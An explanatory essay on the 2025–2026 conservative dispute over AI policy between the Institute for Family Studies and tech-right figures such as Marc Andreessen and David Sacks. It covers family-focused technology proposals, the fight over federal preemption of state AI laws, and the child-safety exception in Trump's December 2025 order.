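# The Institute for Family Studies against the tech right: the conservative dispute over AI policy, 2025 to 2026

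## Who the two sides are and what each wants from technology

The Institute for Family Studies (IFS) is a conservative think tank in Charlottesville, Virginia, that studies marriage, children and the family. Since 2025 its writers have opposed the part of the American right that wants companies to build artificial intelligence fast and governments to regulate it lightly. Their chief opponents are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), its co-founder Marc Andreessen, and David Sacks, an investor who held the AI post in Donald Trump's White House until March 2026. Both sides belong to Trump's coalition and have tried to win over his administration. The dispute has been mostly about laws, but it grew out of a disagreement about what technology is for.

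The "tech right" usually means the technology investors, founders and officials who allied with the Trump administration and favor light AI regulation. The Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard's views on trade* counts Elon Musk, Andreessen and Sacks among them and calls the group business-oriented and relatively materialist. "Accelerationism" is the view that companies should develop and deploy AI as fast as possible, with few legal obstacles. IFS writers apply the word to their opponents in general, though not all of them use it for themselves, as Andreessen does. "Preemption" means federal law overriding state law on the same matter, and the more state law it displaces, the broader it is. Preemption matters a great deal to IFS because most of its successes have been in state legislatures.

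### The people

IFS began working on technology because of parents' concerns. Michael Toscano told Chris Bullivant in *Putting Family First in Technology* that he and the institute's founder, the sociologist Brad Wilcox, met several dozen mothers in Richmond, Virginia, in 2019 who said their children's addiction to electronic devices was the biggest threat to their families. Toscano later stepped down as executive director to run the Family First Technology Initiative, which writes reports and model policies. On its *Family First Technology Initiative* page, IFS credits the program's child-safety work with more than a dozen laws around the country.

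Toscano is the main IFS writer on AI. Jared Hayden, a policy fellow, works on chatbots, social media and AI in schools. According to his IFS profile, he used to research the harms of transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Daniel Cochrane was at the Heritage Foundation, a much larger conservative think tank, during the 2025 fight over preemption, and has since written for IFS on who should control data. Lyman Stone, a demographer, and Grant Bailey, a researcher, work with population and survey data.

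On the other side, a16z invests in young technology companies, many of them AI companies, so it has a financial stake in the rules as well as a philosophy about them. Sacks, who had been one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley, had the official power. Trump named him "White House AI and crypto czar" on December 5, 2024, to guide policy on both technologies and make America the global leader in them (Fortune, 2024). On March 26, 2026, Sacks said on Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, Reuters reported. That status allows only 130 days of service, which he had spread out. An administration official confirmed his departure to the Daily Signal, where Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, reported that his new position was co-chair of the president's council of advisors on science and technology,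 alongside Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser. Sacks therefore kept a formal channel to the president, through a council that makes recommendations on AI and other subjects.

### The family as a constituency

*A Future for the Family* (Toscano, Morell and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of what the family side wants. The religious magazine First Things published the statement on January 29, 2025, and IFS issued it as a brief in February. Toscano's co-authors were Clare Morell and Brad Littlejohn of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the political scientist Jon Askonas, and Emma Waters of Heritage. Catholic News Agency (*Catholics back new pro-family agenda on technology and human flourishing*, 2025) counted 28 signatories, including Heritage's president, Kevin Roberts, the Princeton legal philosopher Robert P. George, and the governor of Utah, Spencer Cox.

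The authors argue that engineers built today's technologies for "military, bureaucratic, and corporate purposes", and that nobody asked what would happen to families. As a result, they say, parents have lost authority, companies trade in children's data and relationships, and the jobs that once supported working-class marriages have gone abroad. They want economic dynamism, but they think the market has failed here and will keep failing, so the law has to steer technology. They want a "re-functionalized household", a home that again does some of the work that society has moved elsewhere.

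Askonas and Toscano had explained that phrase in *Technology for the American Family*, published in National Affairs. Until the late eighteenth century, people mostly made cloth, candles, food and wine at home or in attached workshops and gardens, and the word "economy" comes from the Greek for managing a household. Industry then moved that work out of the home. They seem to think that a family that earns, makes things and teaches together has more to hold it together than one that shares only a house and screens.

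Ten principles follow, only a few of them about AI. The test throughout is whether a technology supplements human goods or replaces them. The proposals include protecting sexuality from AI companions and sex robots, slowing automation where it threatens a "family wage", taking screens out of the center of the classroom, giving citizens ownership of their data, and rejecting radical life extension. Other proposals support the use of technology, including open-source software, a legal right to repair one's own devices, flexible work from home and a new crewed space program.

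What it would mean for the family to be a "primary constituency" of technology policy became clearer in March 2025, when Toscano and Hayden (2025), in *Protecting the Family in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, answered the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. They praised Trump for naming "human flourishing" first among the aims of his AI policy, ahead of economic competitiveness and national security, and then tried to hold him to it. They made five proposals:

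- a President's Council on Technology and the Family;
- regular assessments, by every federal agency that funds or regulates AI, of the effect on families;
- people with expertise on the family in the committees that direct federal AI research;
- retraining and aid for workers who lose their jobs to automation;
- protection of minors from AI-generated sexual images, chatbots sold as friends or partners, and similar harms.

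The assessments would use questions from a 1999 appropriations act, including whether a project strengthens or erodes the stability of marriage and whether it helps the family perform its functions or outsources them. The argument about jobs is that men with good work are more likely to marry. Trucking employs millions of working-class men and has relatively high marriage rates, so self-driving trucks could break up families as well as eliminate jobs. Under the heading of protecting minors, Toscano and Hayden also call for keeping AI sexual and romantic companions off the American market altogether, for adults as well as minors.

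IFS writers have since moved further from simple safety rules. In a March 2026 essay for Mere Orthodoxy, Toscano called measures to make chatbots and phones safer for children "limited remedies" and argued that more poor and working-class households should be able to disconnect. These households spend more time on social media than rich ones. In *Building a Family-first Digital Economy*, Cochrane (2026) proposed a legal right for families, churches and small businesses to form associations that would bargain with technology companies over the use of their data, as a union bargains over wages. He reasons that because people produce data together, neither a single user clicking "accept" nor a federal privacy agency can represent them well.

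### Andreessen's moral case for speed

Andreessen first made his case in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words. He called the development of AI a "moral obligation" that people have to themselves and to their children (Fortune, 2023; SiliconANGLE, 2023). IFS later put his words to voters in a poll. He wrote that every child would have an AI tutor, "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful", which would stay at the child's side through each stage of development with "the machine version of infinite love".

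Andreessen (2023) gives a fuller argument in a second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023. He argues that everything good depends on growth, which comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he sees technology as the only lasting source. He thinks markets are the best way to produce it, since no central planner knows enough to do so. He also thinks markets spread the benefits widely, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep about 2% of the value they create and the other 98% goes to everyone else. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" that speeds all of this up. Because AI could prevent many deaths, from disease to car crashes, he argues that slowing it down causes deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". He endorses accelerationism,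 which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development".

The murder claim is the weakest step. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) asked who was calling for a slowdown of AI in medicine and asked about the lives that AI might end. A rule against romantic chatbots for teenagers would not delay a cancer drug unless every rule slows the whole field. More important for the quarrel with IFS, the Nordhaus figure describes how sellers and everyone else divide the gains from an invention but leaves out the losses of people who never chose it. Askonas and Toscano have those losses in mind when they call the sudden firing of American truckers a "massive negative externality".

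On work, Andreessen argues that comparative advantage, the principle that even the best producer gains by buying most things from others, guarantees high employment whatever machines can do, and that rising productivity pushes wages up. The principle does imply that people will have something worth trading, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum for what they earn from it. It also doesn't predict how a fifty-year-old trucker will fare over the next three years, during which his marriage may fail.

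Andreessen has not retreated from the manifesto's position since. In a later interview at the Hoover Institution, he recalled an unspoken "Deal" in 1990s Silicon Valley, under which a founder built a company, created jobs and made the world better through the technology itself. This reflects the same moral view as the manifesto, that building is in itself a service to others. On January 1, 2026, a16z reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) conversation about the manifesto.

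### Boyle's offer and Rosen's answer

Katherine Boyle, a general partner at a16z, tried to join the two causes in a speech at the American Enterprise Institute in Washington on February 24, 2025. The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, co-hosted the event. The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government*, a hostile commentary, reproduces long passages of the speech. "All of history is a war between the family and the state," Boyle said, and she argued that the state had been winning for decades. In her view, the technology industry could either serve the state, as she thought the big platforms had done during the Covid pandemic, or ally itself with decentralized authority, of which the family is the greatest example. She wanted more work from home, cheaper education through AI tutors and a culture that honors parents.

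Boyle's account of how the family weakened in the twentieth century is a problem for her argument, because it begins with mothers and fathers leaving the home for factories and companies, drawn mostly by employers. Askonas and Toscano start from much the same event. Ari Schulman, the editor of The New Atlantis and a signatory of the family statement, asked her whether social conservatives had been wrong to treat technology companies as the villain for some fifteen years. Boyle replied that critics worried too much about digital technology and too little about biological technology, which she attributed to the biotech industry rather than Silicon Valley.

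Christine Rosen, another signatory, responded in *Look at what technologists do, not what they say* (The New Atlantis, 2025). She wrote that American families face an unregulated market, not a state that forbids them to have children. She challenged Boyle's line between software and biology with the example of Orchid Health, a company that sells genetic screening of embryos and that she places squarely in Silicon Valley. She also contrasted the talk of family with a16z's investments, especially the $150 million it put into Roblox in 2020. Almost half the users of Roblox, a gaming platform, are 13 or under.

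The Roblox investment is a real test of the firm's claim to be on the side of parents. Rosen's figures on Etsy, the online craft market that Boyle had praised as a living for mothers at home, are weaker evidence. Rosen reports that the average seller makes under $3,000 a year, that 26% of shops count as successful full-time businesses and that 74% eventually fail. Those two shares add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out mothers who want a small part-time income and get it. Rosen also writes that many technologists keep their own children away from their products, but she names none.

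The two sides disagree most directly about AI tutors. Boyle, like Andreessen, described the AI tutor as "infinitely patient", and she cited the psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who found in the 1980s that pupils with a personal tutor did far better than pupils in an ordinary class. Rosen objected that Bloom's tutors were human beings. Toscano went further in 2026 on the Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Chatbots Are a Rival to the Family*, arguing that infinite patience can itself harm a child's growth. Trials can settle whether software matches Bloom's results, but not whether a child ought to learn from someone who gets tired. The IFS test of whether a technology helps the family or outsources its functions gives no clear answer either, because an AI tutor used at home could count as homeschooling or as a substitute for a parent.

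### Common ground

The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Toscano and Hayden expect AI to raise productivity and bring factories back to America. Boyle's wish for work from home also appears in the family statement. Andreessen lists "depopulation" among his enemies and would like to see 50 billion people. He values them largely as a source of ideas and further growth, while IFS cares whether they grow up with married parents.

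Both camps also belong to a political right that distrusts "woke" AI, meaning models whose makers have trained them toward progressive opinions, but the tech right emphasizes this much more. In his June 2023 essay, Andreessen warned against letting "the thought police suppress A.I." (Gordon 2023, *'Don't let the thought police suppress A.I.,' argues Marc Andreessen*). He traced the danger to activists who had earlier pressed social media companies to remove content. The family statement and the IFS proposals of March 2025 barely mention political bias. Their complaints about the platforms concern addiction, pornography and parental authority.

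The two sides even share some suspicion of government. Toscano told Bullivant that defense and intelligence contracts had produced every underlying technology in the smartphone. That overstates their role, since civilian research also contributed a good deal, including the web. But the military did pay for the foundations of the internet, and Congress then shielded platforms from liability for what their users post. Boyle wants the state out of its partnership with industry, while Toscano concludes that a government that helped build these products owes families some protection from them.

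Andreessen and his critics both claim Thomas Sowell's "constrained vision", which takes human beings as they are and distrusts grand designs. Andreessen calls himself an adherent. In the summer of 2026, The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance* used the phrase against accelerationism, arguing that people are finite and embodied, born into a particular family and place, and that no technology should remake them. Sowell's idea covers both markets and inherited custom, but Andreessen takes up mainly the defense of markets, and his critics the defense of custom. Andreessen counts "blind deference to tradition" among his enemies and believes in "overcoming nature". He writes that abundance opens space for religion and for choices about how to live, and he leaves those choices to individuals. IFS thinks a good society has to settle some of them in advance, because children cannot choose the conditions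 they grow up in. Andreessen also borrows a remark that people do things for others only out of love, money or force, and that love doesn't scale. Households run on love, and IFS wants to give them back an economic role.

In September 2025, Toscano told the National Conservatism Conference that the administration should include both movements and make them negotiate, as Littlejohn reported in WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*. The New Atlantis essay argued that the alliance Boyle proposed had already collapsed, and that rival ideas of the person had made this inevitable. "Inevitable" may be too strong, since Mother Jones (2026) found Boyle and the investor Peter Thiel still making a religious case for technology that April. But the essay's evidence came from policy, where it described technology companies getting their way and social conservatives getting little. That evidence included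 the administration's repeated attempts to stop the states from regulating AI.

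## The argument over overriding state AI laws

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans wrote a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill that carried most of Trump's domestic program. It would have barred states and localities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", without putting federal rules in their place. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* announced an open letter in which 260 state lawmakers, including 130 Republicans and 129 Democrats, asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

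Toscano and Hayden published *Republicans Must Say No to the AI Regulation Moratorium* in Newsweek on June 17, 2025. They wrote that parents angry about smartphones and workers anxious about automation had helped return Trump to office, hoping for a "human-first" technology policy. Instead, they wrote, the Republican Party had gone back to its "old libertarian habits" in its effort to beat China. In *Young Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium*, published in Compact, they asked whether Congress would let the industry exploit families "for another ten years".

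IFS had a particular reason to fear the moratorium's phrase "automated decision systems". Because software chooses what appears in a teenager's social media feed, a court could have read the phrase as covering the state social media laws that IFS had worked for. Other Republicans had other worries. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, whom The Dispatch called one of the party's most vocal opponents of the moratorium, asked whether America would still have assistants, accountants and lawyers.

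On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) credits Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, with leading the effort. Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* instead credits Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The margin overstates the opposition to preemption, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

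### From the defense bill to the White House framework

The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to revive preemption that autumn by attaching it to the annual defense bill. The Institute for Family Studies objected that the text was not public, so voters could not know what their representatives were bargaining over. Congressional leaders dropped the idea in early December.

Trump then acted alone. In an order of December 11, 2025, he directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered "onerous". States with listed laws could lose part of their federal broadband money. The Verge Today's *David sacks ai executive order* describes a November draft that gave the work to four agencies, including the Justice and Commerce departments. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group,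 was surprised that the draft did not name the government's technical bodies, such as its center for AI standards.

A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override one, and a court can strike one down, so Trump's order had to work through lawsuits, money and pressure. The lawyer Charlie Bullock explained to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) that Trump also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft recommendations for a federal law.

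The White House published those recommendations on March 20, 2026. Engine's *Digesting Trump's AI wishlist for Congress*, written for startups, describes a seven-part framework with no legislative text. In it, the White House asked Congress to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws and to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI, while letting them keep their general laws against fraud and other harms. IFS replied in April with a memo by Hayden, its fullest answer to the case Sacks had been making since December.

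### The case for one rulebook

Sacks made that case in an X post titled "One Rulebook for AI" on December 8, 2025, three days before Trump signed the order. He denied that he was proposing an "AI amnesty" or a moratorium and called the matter "a question of jurisdiction", Benzinga (2025) reported. A company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. Sacks called this "clearly interstate commerce" in a passage quoted by MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog. He argued that the Constitution's framers had intended to reserve such activity for federal regulation.

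Few lawyers doubt that Congress may regulate AI under the Commerce Clause, which gives it power over trade among the states. It is much less clear that the clause stops states from regulating AI when Congress has not acted. Courts read some limits on state laws into the clause, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. They ask whether a state law discriminates against out-of-state businesses, and whether its burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

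In a September 2025 essay, a16z argued that state laws on how companies build models could fail the test that weighs a law's burdens against its benefits, because much of the burden falls on people outside the state. It advised states to regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave the regulation of model development to Congress. The administration adopted the same legal theory when it told the task force to challenge state laws as unconstitutional regulation of interstate commerce.

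The theory has a poor recent record. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, cited several articles on the uncertain limits on state laws that affect business elsewhere. The task force may therefore lose many of its cases. For Sacks, this is also a reason to want a federal statute. If the courts allow California to set terms for pig farmers in Iowa, they may allow it to set terms for AI developers too, and then only Congress can stop it.

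The most serious part of Sacks's argument concerned California. He was writing partly for Republicans such as Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who wanted to keep their own power to regulate. He told them that red-state laws against political bias would have "limited effectiveness", because blue states like California have the most market power and the closest connection to AI development. Vice President JD Vance had made a similar point about "progressive" states, according to Schneier on Security. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave Congress a historical version of the argument in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, saying that America would not have come to lead the world in digital technology if even one "California Computer Commission" had licensed computing in the 1990s.

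Sacks's example gives his argument weaker support. He wrote that California, Colorado and Illinois were trying to penalize "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that disadvantage a protected group, and that such "ideological meddling" had produced the "black George Washington". That image came from Google's Gemini, which had drawn historical figures as ethnically diverse. Google withdrew the feature that produced it in February 2024, before Colorado enacted its law in May, so the law did not cause the error.

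He also argued that small companies suffer most. "You have 50 different states running in 50 different directions," he told Bloomberg Television on December 12, adding that compliance would be hard for startups (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025)). Large companies can afford more lawyers, but how much this matters depends on the law. Colorado's requires impact assessments from businesses that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, and a small firm could find that expensive. The California and New York laws that make developers publish safety plans for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, apply to a few very large companies.

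Later in December, a16z sent Congress a nine-part proposal. It would punish harmful uses of AI, protect children, guard against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, and set a single national transparency standard for models. States could still police harmful uses, while the federal government would oversee model development. The other four parts cover training workers, building infrastructure, funding research and using AI in public services. The proposal was more substantial than the moratorium because it included federal rules. But it would place most of the responsibility on people who misuse models, while IFS wants developers held responsible for dangerous products.

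### Hayden's count

In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) tested the claim about the number of state laws. Sacks had cited more than a thousand state bills in December and 1,200 in March. Hayden pointed out that most bills die, and that most of those that pass don't regulate AI companies. His two sets of figures both happen to give 12%.

| What Hayden counted | Total | Subset | Number | Share |
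|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills in state legislatures, 2025 | 1,136 | Became law | 136 | 12% |
| AI-related laws enacted in 2025 | 136 | Directly regulate AI companies | 26 | 19% |
| AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 | 276 | Regulate AI developers or deployers | 33 | 12% |

The 2025 figures come from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation. Together, they mean about one bill in 44 became a law that binds AI companies. Hayden analyzed the 276 laws himself, using lists from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures. A "deployer" is a person or organization that uses an AI system, such as an employer that screens applicants with one. The 33 laws came from only 12 states, a few of them Republican.

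Many of the other laws do not regulate the AI industry. Hawaii paid for a program to forecast wildfires with AI, and other states set up committees to study the technology. Montana passed a "right to compute" law that limits what government may restrict. Thirty-eight states passed laws on deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings of real people, and many of those laws punish the person who makes or spreads a sexual image. It is a mistake to count all of these laws as burdens on AI developers, and Hayden's memo is a good answer to the "1,200" figure.

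It is less convincing on the trend. MultiState found 26 laws that directly regulated AI companies in 2025, and Hayden found 33 over three years. If the two used similar definitions, states passed roughly four-fifths of these laws in 2025, the last of the three years. Sacks was also talking about bills introduced in 2026, and nobody knew in April which of them would pass.

The count also doesn't establish the "consensus" in Hayden's title. He argues that the states "share very similar concerns", which seems true, but companies have to comply with each law's specific requirements, and those differ. Hayden mentions in his notes that bills define "high risk" differently. In Texas, worse results for a protected group don't by themselves prove that a developer or user of AI intended to discriminate, whereas Colorado's law covers unequal effects as well as unequal treatment. California lets people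 harmed by a companion chatbot sue, while New Hampshire leaves enforcement of its chatbot law to the attorney general. A company could probably obey all of these laws by following the strictest rule on each point, so "patchwork" is a fair description, but Sacks's word, "contradiction", is too strong.

When companies follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, they also let that state set the rules for the others. A developer cannot easily train one model for Colorado and another for Kansas, and a company with a safety procedure for New York will probably use it in Ohio. A single law in a large enough market would have this effect whether 12 states have such laws or 40, and Hayden's figures don't address that possibility. One of his own examples supports Sacks. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the discrimination law in 2024 but warned that it could hamper new technology,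 and said he would prefer a federal framework. The legislature then put off enforcement until June 30, 2026.

IFS could fairly reply that Sacks had shown a need for a federal standard, but the moratorium would have removed state law without supplying one. The December order had a similar weakness because it directed federal lawyers to challenge state laws before Congress had written a replacement. If their suits had succeeded quickly, AI companies would have had little reason to bargain over a federal law.

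### The preemption that IFS accepts

Hayden calls preemption "a normal component of American life" and cites the Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law supreme over state law. But he objects that technology lobbyists have sought the broadest version they could get. Citing an analysis by Bullock, he writes that earlier attempts at preemption would very likely have ended existing state regulation of social media.

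The difference between broad and narrow preemption is largely whether a federal law sets a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from demanding more than Congress does, while a floor requires every company to meet the federal rule but lets states add to it. Hayden's model was a draft by Blackburn, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would let states pass stronger protections for children and consumers. When he wrote, she had published the draft but not introduced it.

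Cochrane and Toscano praised the draft at greater length in *Four 'C'heers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*. It has 17 titles, several of them built from bills with support in both parties. Among other things, it would:

- let the federal government, state attorneys general and private parties sue over defective AI products;
- end Section 230, the platforms' liability shield, after two years;
- require outside audits of AI systems for political bias;
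- make companies report jobs lost to AI every quarter;
- hold people and platforms liable for unauthorized AI copies of an artist's voice or likeness;
- make data center operators cover the higher electricity costs they cause, as a condition of federal incentives.

The plan also includes restrictions on chatbots for minors, which matter most to IFS. It appeals to IFS because it would create duties that most states have never imposed, whereas earlier preemption plans would have overridden state laws and offered nothing in return.

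The "four Cs" in the title are children, creators, conservatives and communities. Sacks had used the phrase in "One Rulebook" for a list of objections he wanted to answer, with censorship in place of conservatives. He wrote that states could still regulate for child safety and decide on local AI infrastructure, that copyright was already a federal matter, and that Washington could prevent censorship better than the states. He was replying to worries that conservatives had already raised, so he may not have coined the phrase. But because he had used it and the White House had built its March framework around it, his critics could hold him to it. Blackburn and IFS treated the four Cs as requirements for a federal law, so Cochrane and Toscano could present a bill far stricter than anything Sacks wanted as the fulfillment of Trump's own policy.

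This required some flexibility from IFS, which had said little about political bias in its proposals of early 2025 but now gave the subject its own section. Blackburn also told IFS that Congress should "solve the patchwork of state laws that has hindered AI innovation". Cochrane and Toscano quoted her approvingly in the same season that their colleague Hayden was denying that a harmful patchwork existed. A law that lets every state add consumer protections would satisfy IFS, but it would leave much of the patchwork in place and so would not solve the problem that Sacks described.

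### Federal legislation in December 2026

Other members of Congress have sought a compromise. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. This ban is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would have lasted ten years and covered AI systems of every kind. The ban might not affect most state chatbot laws, since they govern how a finished product treats its users.

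The draft satisfied neither side. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Within a week a leading House Democrat had undercut it, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as split between compromise and sweeping regulation. On July 23 Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, place heavier duties on larger developers, and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)).

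Senators went further in their own negotiations. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, could not tell whether the senators would introduce a bill before the election. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress to regulate or promote the industry.

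Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. AI immediately became an issue in the contest for Senate Democratic leader. In a letter of November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He proposed a select committee on AI, outside evaluation of models and perhaps a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human control. He did not mention state laws. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for the leadership, answered with a plan for mandatory independent evaluations and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

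As of early December, Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI laws, and those laws stand unless a court blocks them. Democrats expect to move quickly, but McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, predicted stiff opposition from the administration, and Trump can veto whatever they pass. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the election could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

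If a federal standard does come, it will probably look more like the bargains of 2026 than the moratorium of 2025, preempting some state laws in exchange for real duties on developers. That is closer to what IFS asked for, though Democrats will have a large part in writing it. When Sacks first argued for one rulebook, MRC Free Speech America noted that some conservative states feared a future Democratic administration could use a single federal standard against them.

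## Child safety, competition with China and the Utah bill

Sacks wanted a single federal rulebook largely because of China. He gave the full argument to the radio host Hugh Hewitt on December 16, 2025, in *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, and added a figure the following June. It runs in four steps:

1. America cannot stay the world's leading economy unless it leads in AI, and the technology also matters a great deal for national security.
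2. China is the only other country with the talent and technology to win. Sacks put the American lead at "six to nine months" in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* and said that "every month counts".
3. A country that falls behind may not catch up. Software developers gather around the leading platform, which makes it hard to leave, and Chinese values would spread with Chinese technology.
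4. A patchwork of state laws slows American companies, above all start-ups, and the delay could cost America the race.

He concluded that the rules should be few and national. Andreessen had made the geopolitical part of this argument in his June 2023 essay, where he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. His firm and other companies lobbied for the December 2025 order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

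Trump has used the same argument against federal rules. In May 2026 he put off signing an order that would have created a government testing regime for advanced models. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and said he did not want to get in the way of that (Fortune, *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order*, 2026). The regime would have been a single national rule, so he cannot have been objecting to a patchwork of state laws.

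Sacks applied the argument to state AI laws in general and said he would spare laws that protect children. Others have distinguished child safety laws from other AI laws less carefully. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) warned that nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills could produce a patchwork of their own. Ambrose preferred parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms.

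### Toscano's reply and the evidence on delay

Toscano answered the China argument at the National Conservatism Conference in September 2025. WORLD reported that he shared the panel with Dean Ball, lead author of the White House's AI Action Plan. According to press coverage quoted in the LessWrong post *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, Toscano said the government justified speed by the need to beat China and grow the economy. He called this the message of "a barren life", in which Americans must give up everything, "including a happier future for your children and grandchildren".

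This is an objection to the goal. It would not persuade someone who believes that American children would be worse off in a world run on Chinese technology, and it doesn't show that safety rules impose little burden. Toscano came closer to the practical question in February 2026, when he told Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, that any product coming to market "obviously has to be tested for safety". He found it strange that the industry would exempt what it calls the most powerful product ever developed.

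The evidence on whether such rules slow development is mostly indirect. Sacks's main example was SB 53, California's law on safety plans for frontier models. It is a poor example of a burden on start-ups because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed the law and Meta called it a "positive step", according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, which supports such laws. These responses suggest that the largest companies can accept one law of this kind, but they are weaker evidence that those companies could accept 50.

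The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China was closing the gap for reasons other than American regulation. He is probably right about the past, since the United States has had few binding AI rules, but that does not show what heavier rules would do. Critics also doubted that the administration put the race with China first. Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, complained that China served as a bogeyman until technology companies wanted to sell to it. When asked about Nvidia chips, Sacks told Hewitt that selling China older chips takes revenue from Huawei, China's national champion, and keeps Chinese developers dependent on American software. This argument is coherent, but it means giving Chinese AI some help now for an advantage later. If the administration can accept that trade for Nvidia's sales, it would find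 it harder to rule out, on principle, a few weeks' delay for a safety report.

### What the child-safety exception covers

The child-safety exception was a concession, which Tech Policy Press' *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* traces to the backlash that had helped defeat preemption twice in Congress. The exception is in Section 8 of the December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, where Trump told Sacks and Kratsios to draft a recommendation for a federal law. Their draft "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, data center infrastructure, or how state governments buy and use AI.

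The sections on lawsuits, the list of onerous laws and the withholding of federal money contain no exception for state laws that concern children.

The order lists the areas that the recommendation to Congress had to leave alone, but Sacks described the exception more broadly. At the signing he said of "kids safety" that "we're not pushing back on that", as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. He then told Hewitt that the order listed the areas where the administration would not challenge the states.

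Critics noticed the difference within days. Casey Mock, who teaches technology policy at Duke University and had spoken to governors' offices, wrote in *Tomorrow's Mess* that Sacks seemed to be deliberately misinforming Republican governors about it. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation told its supporters in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI* that the exception covered only Section 8.

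Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford read the text the same way but still expected the exception to restrain enforcement. In *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (2025), she reasoned that suing states over child protection would look terrible and that a small federal staff would have to choose its targets. She predicted that officials would treat the exception as an instruction not to interfere when states regulated chatbots for children.

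The March 2026 framework narrowed the promise. In the children's section of *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to make AI services protect minors and give parents more control. But states would keep only "their own generally applicable laws protecting children", as quoted in IAPP's *Children's online safety, preemption highlight White House's AI policy recommendations*. A generally applicable law binds everyone. For example, a ban on child sexual abuse images applies whether or not AI made them. A law written for companion chatbots might not qualify, although Section 8 would have protected it.

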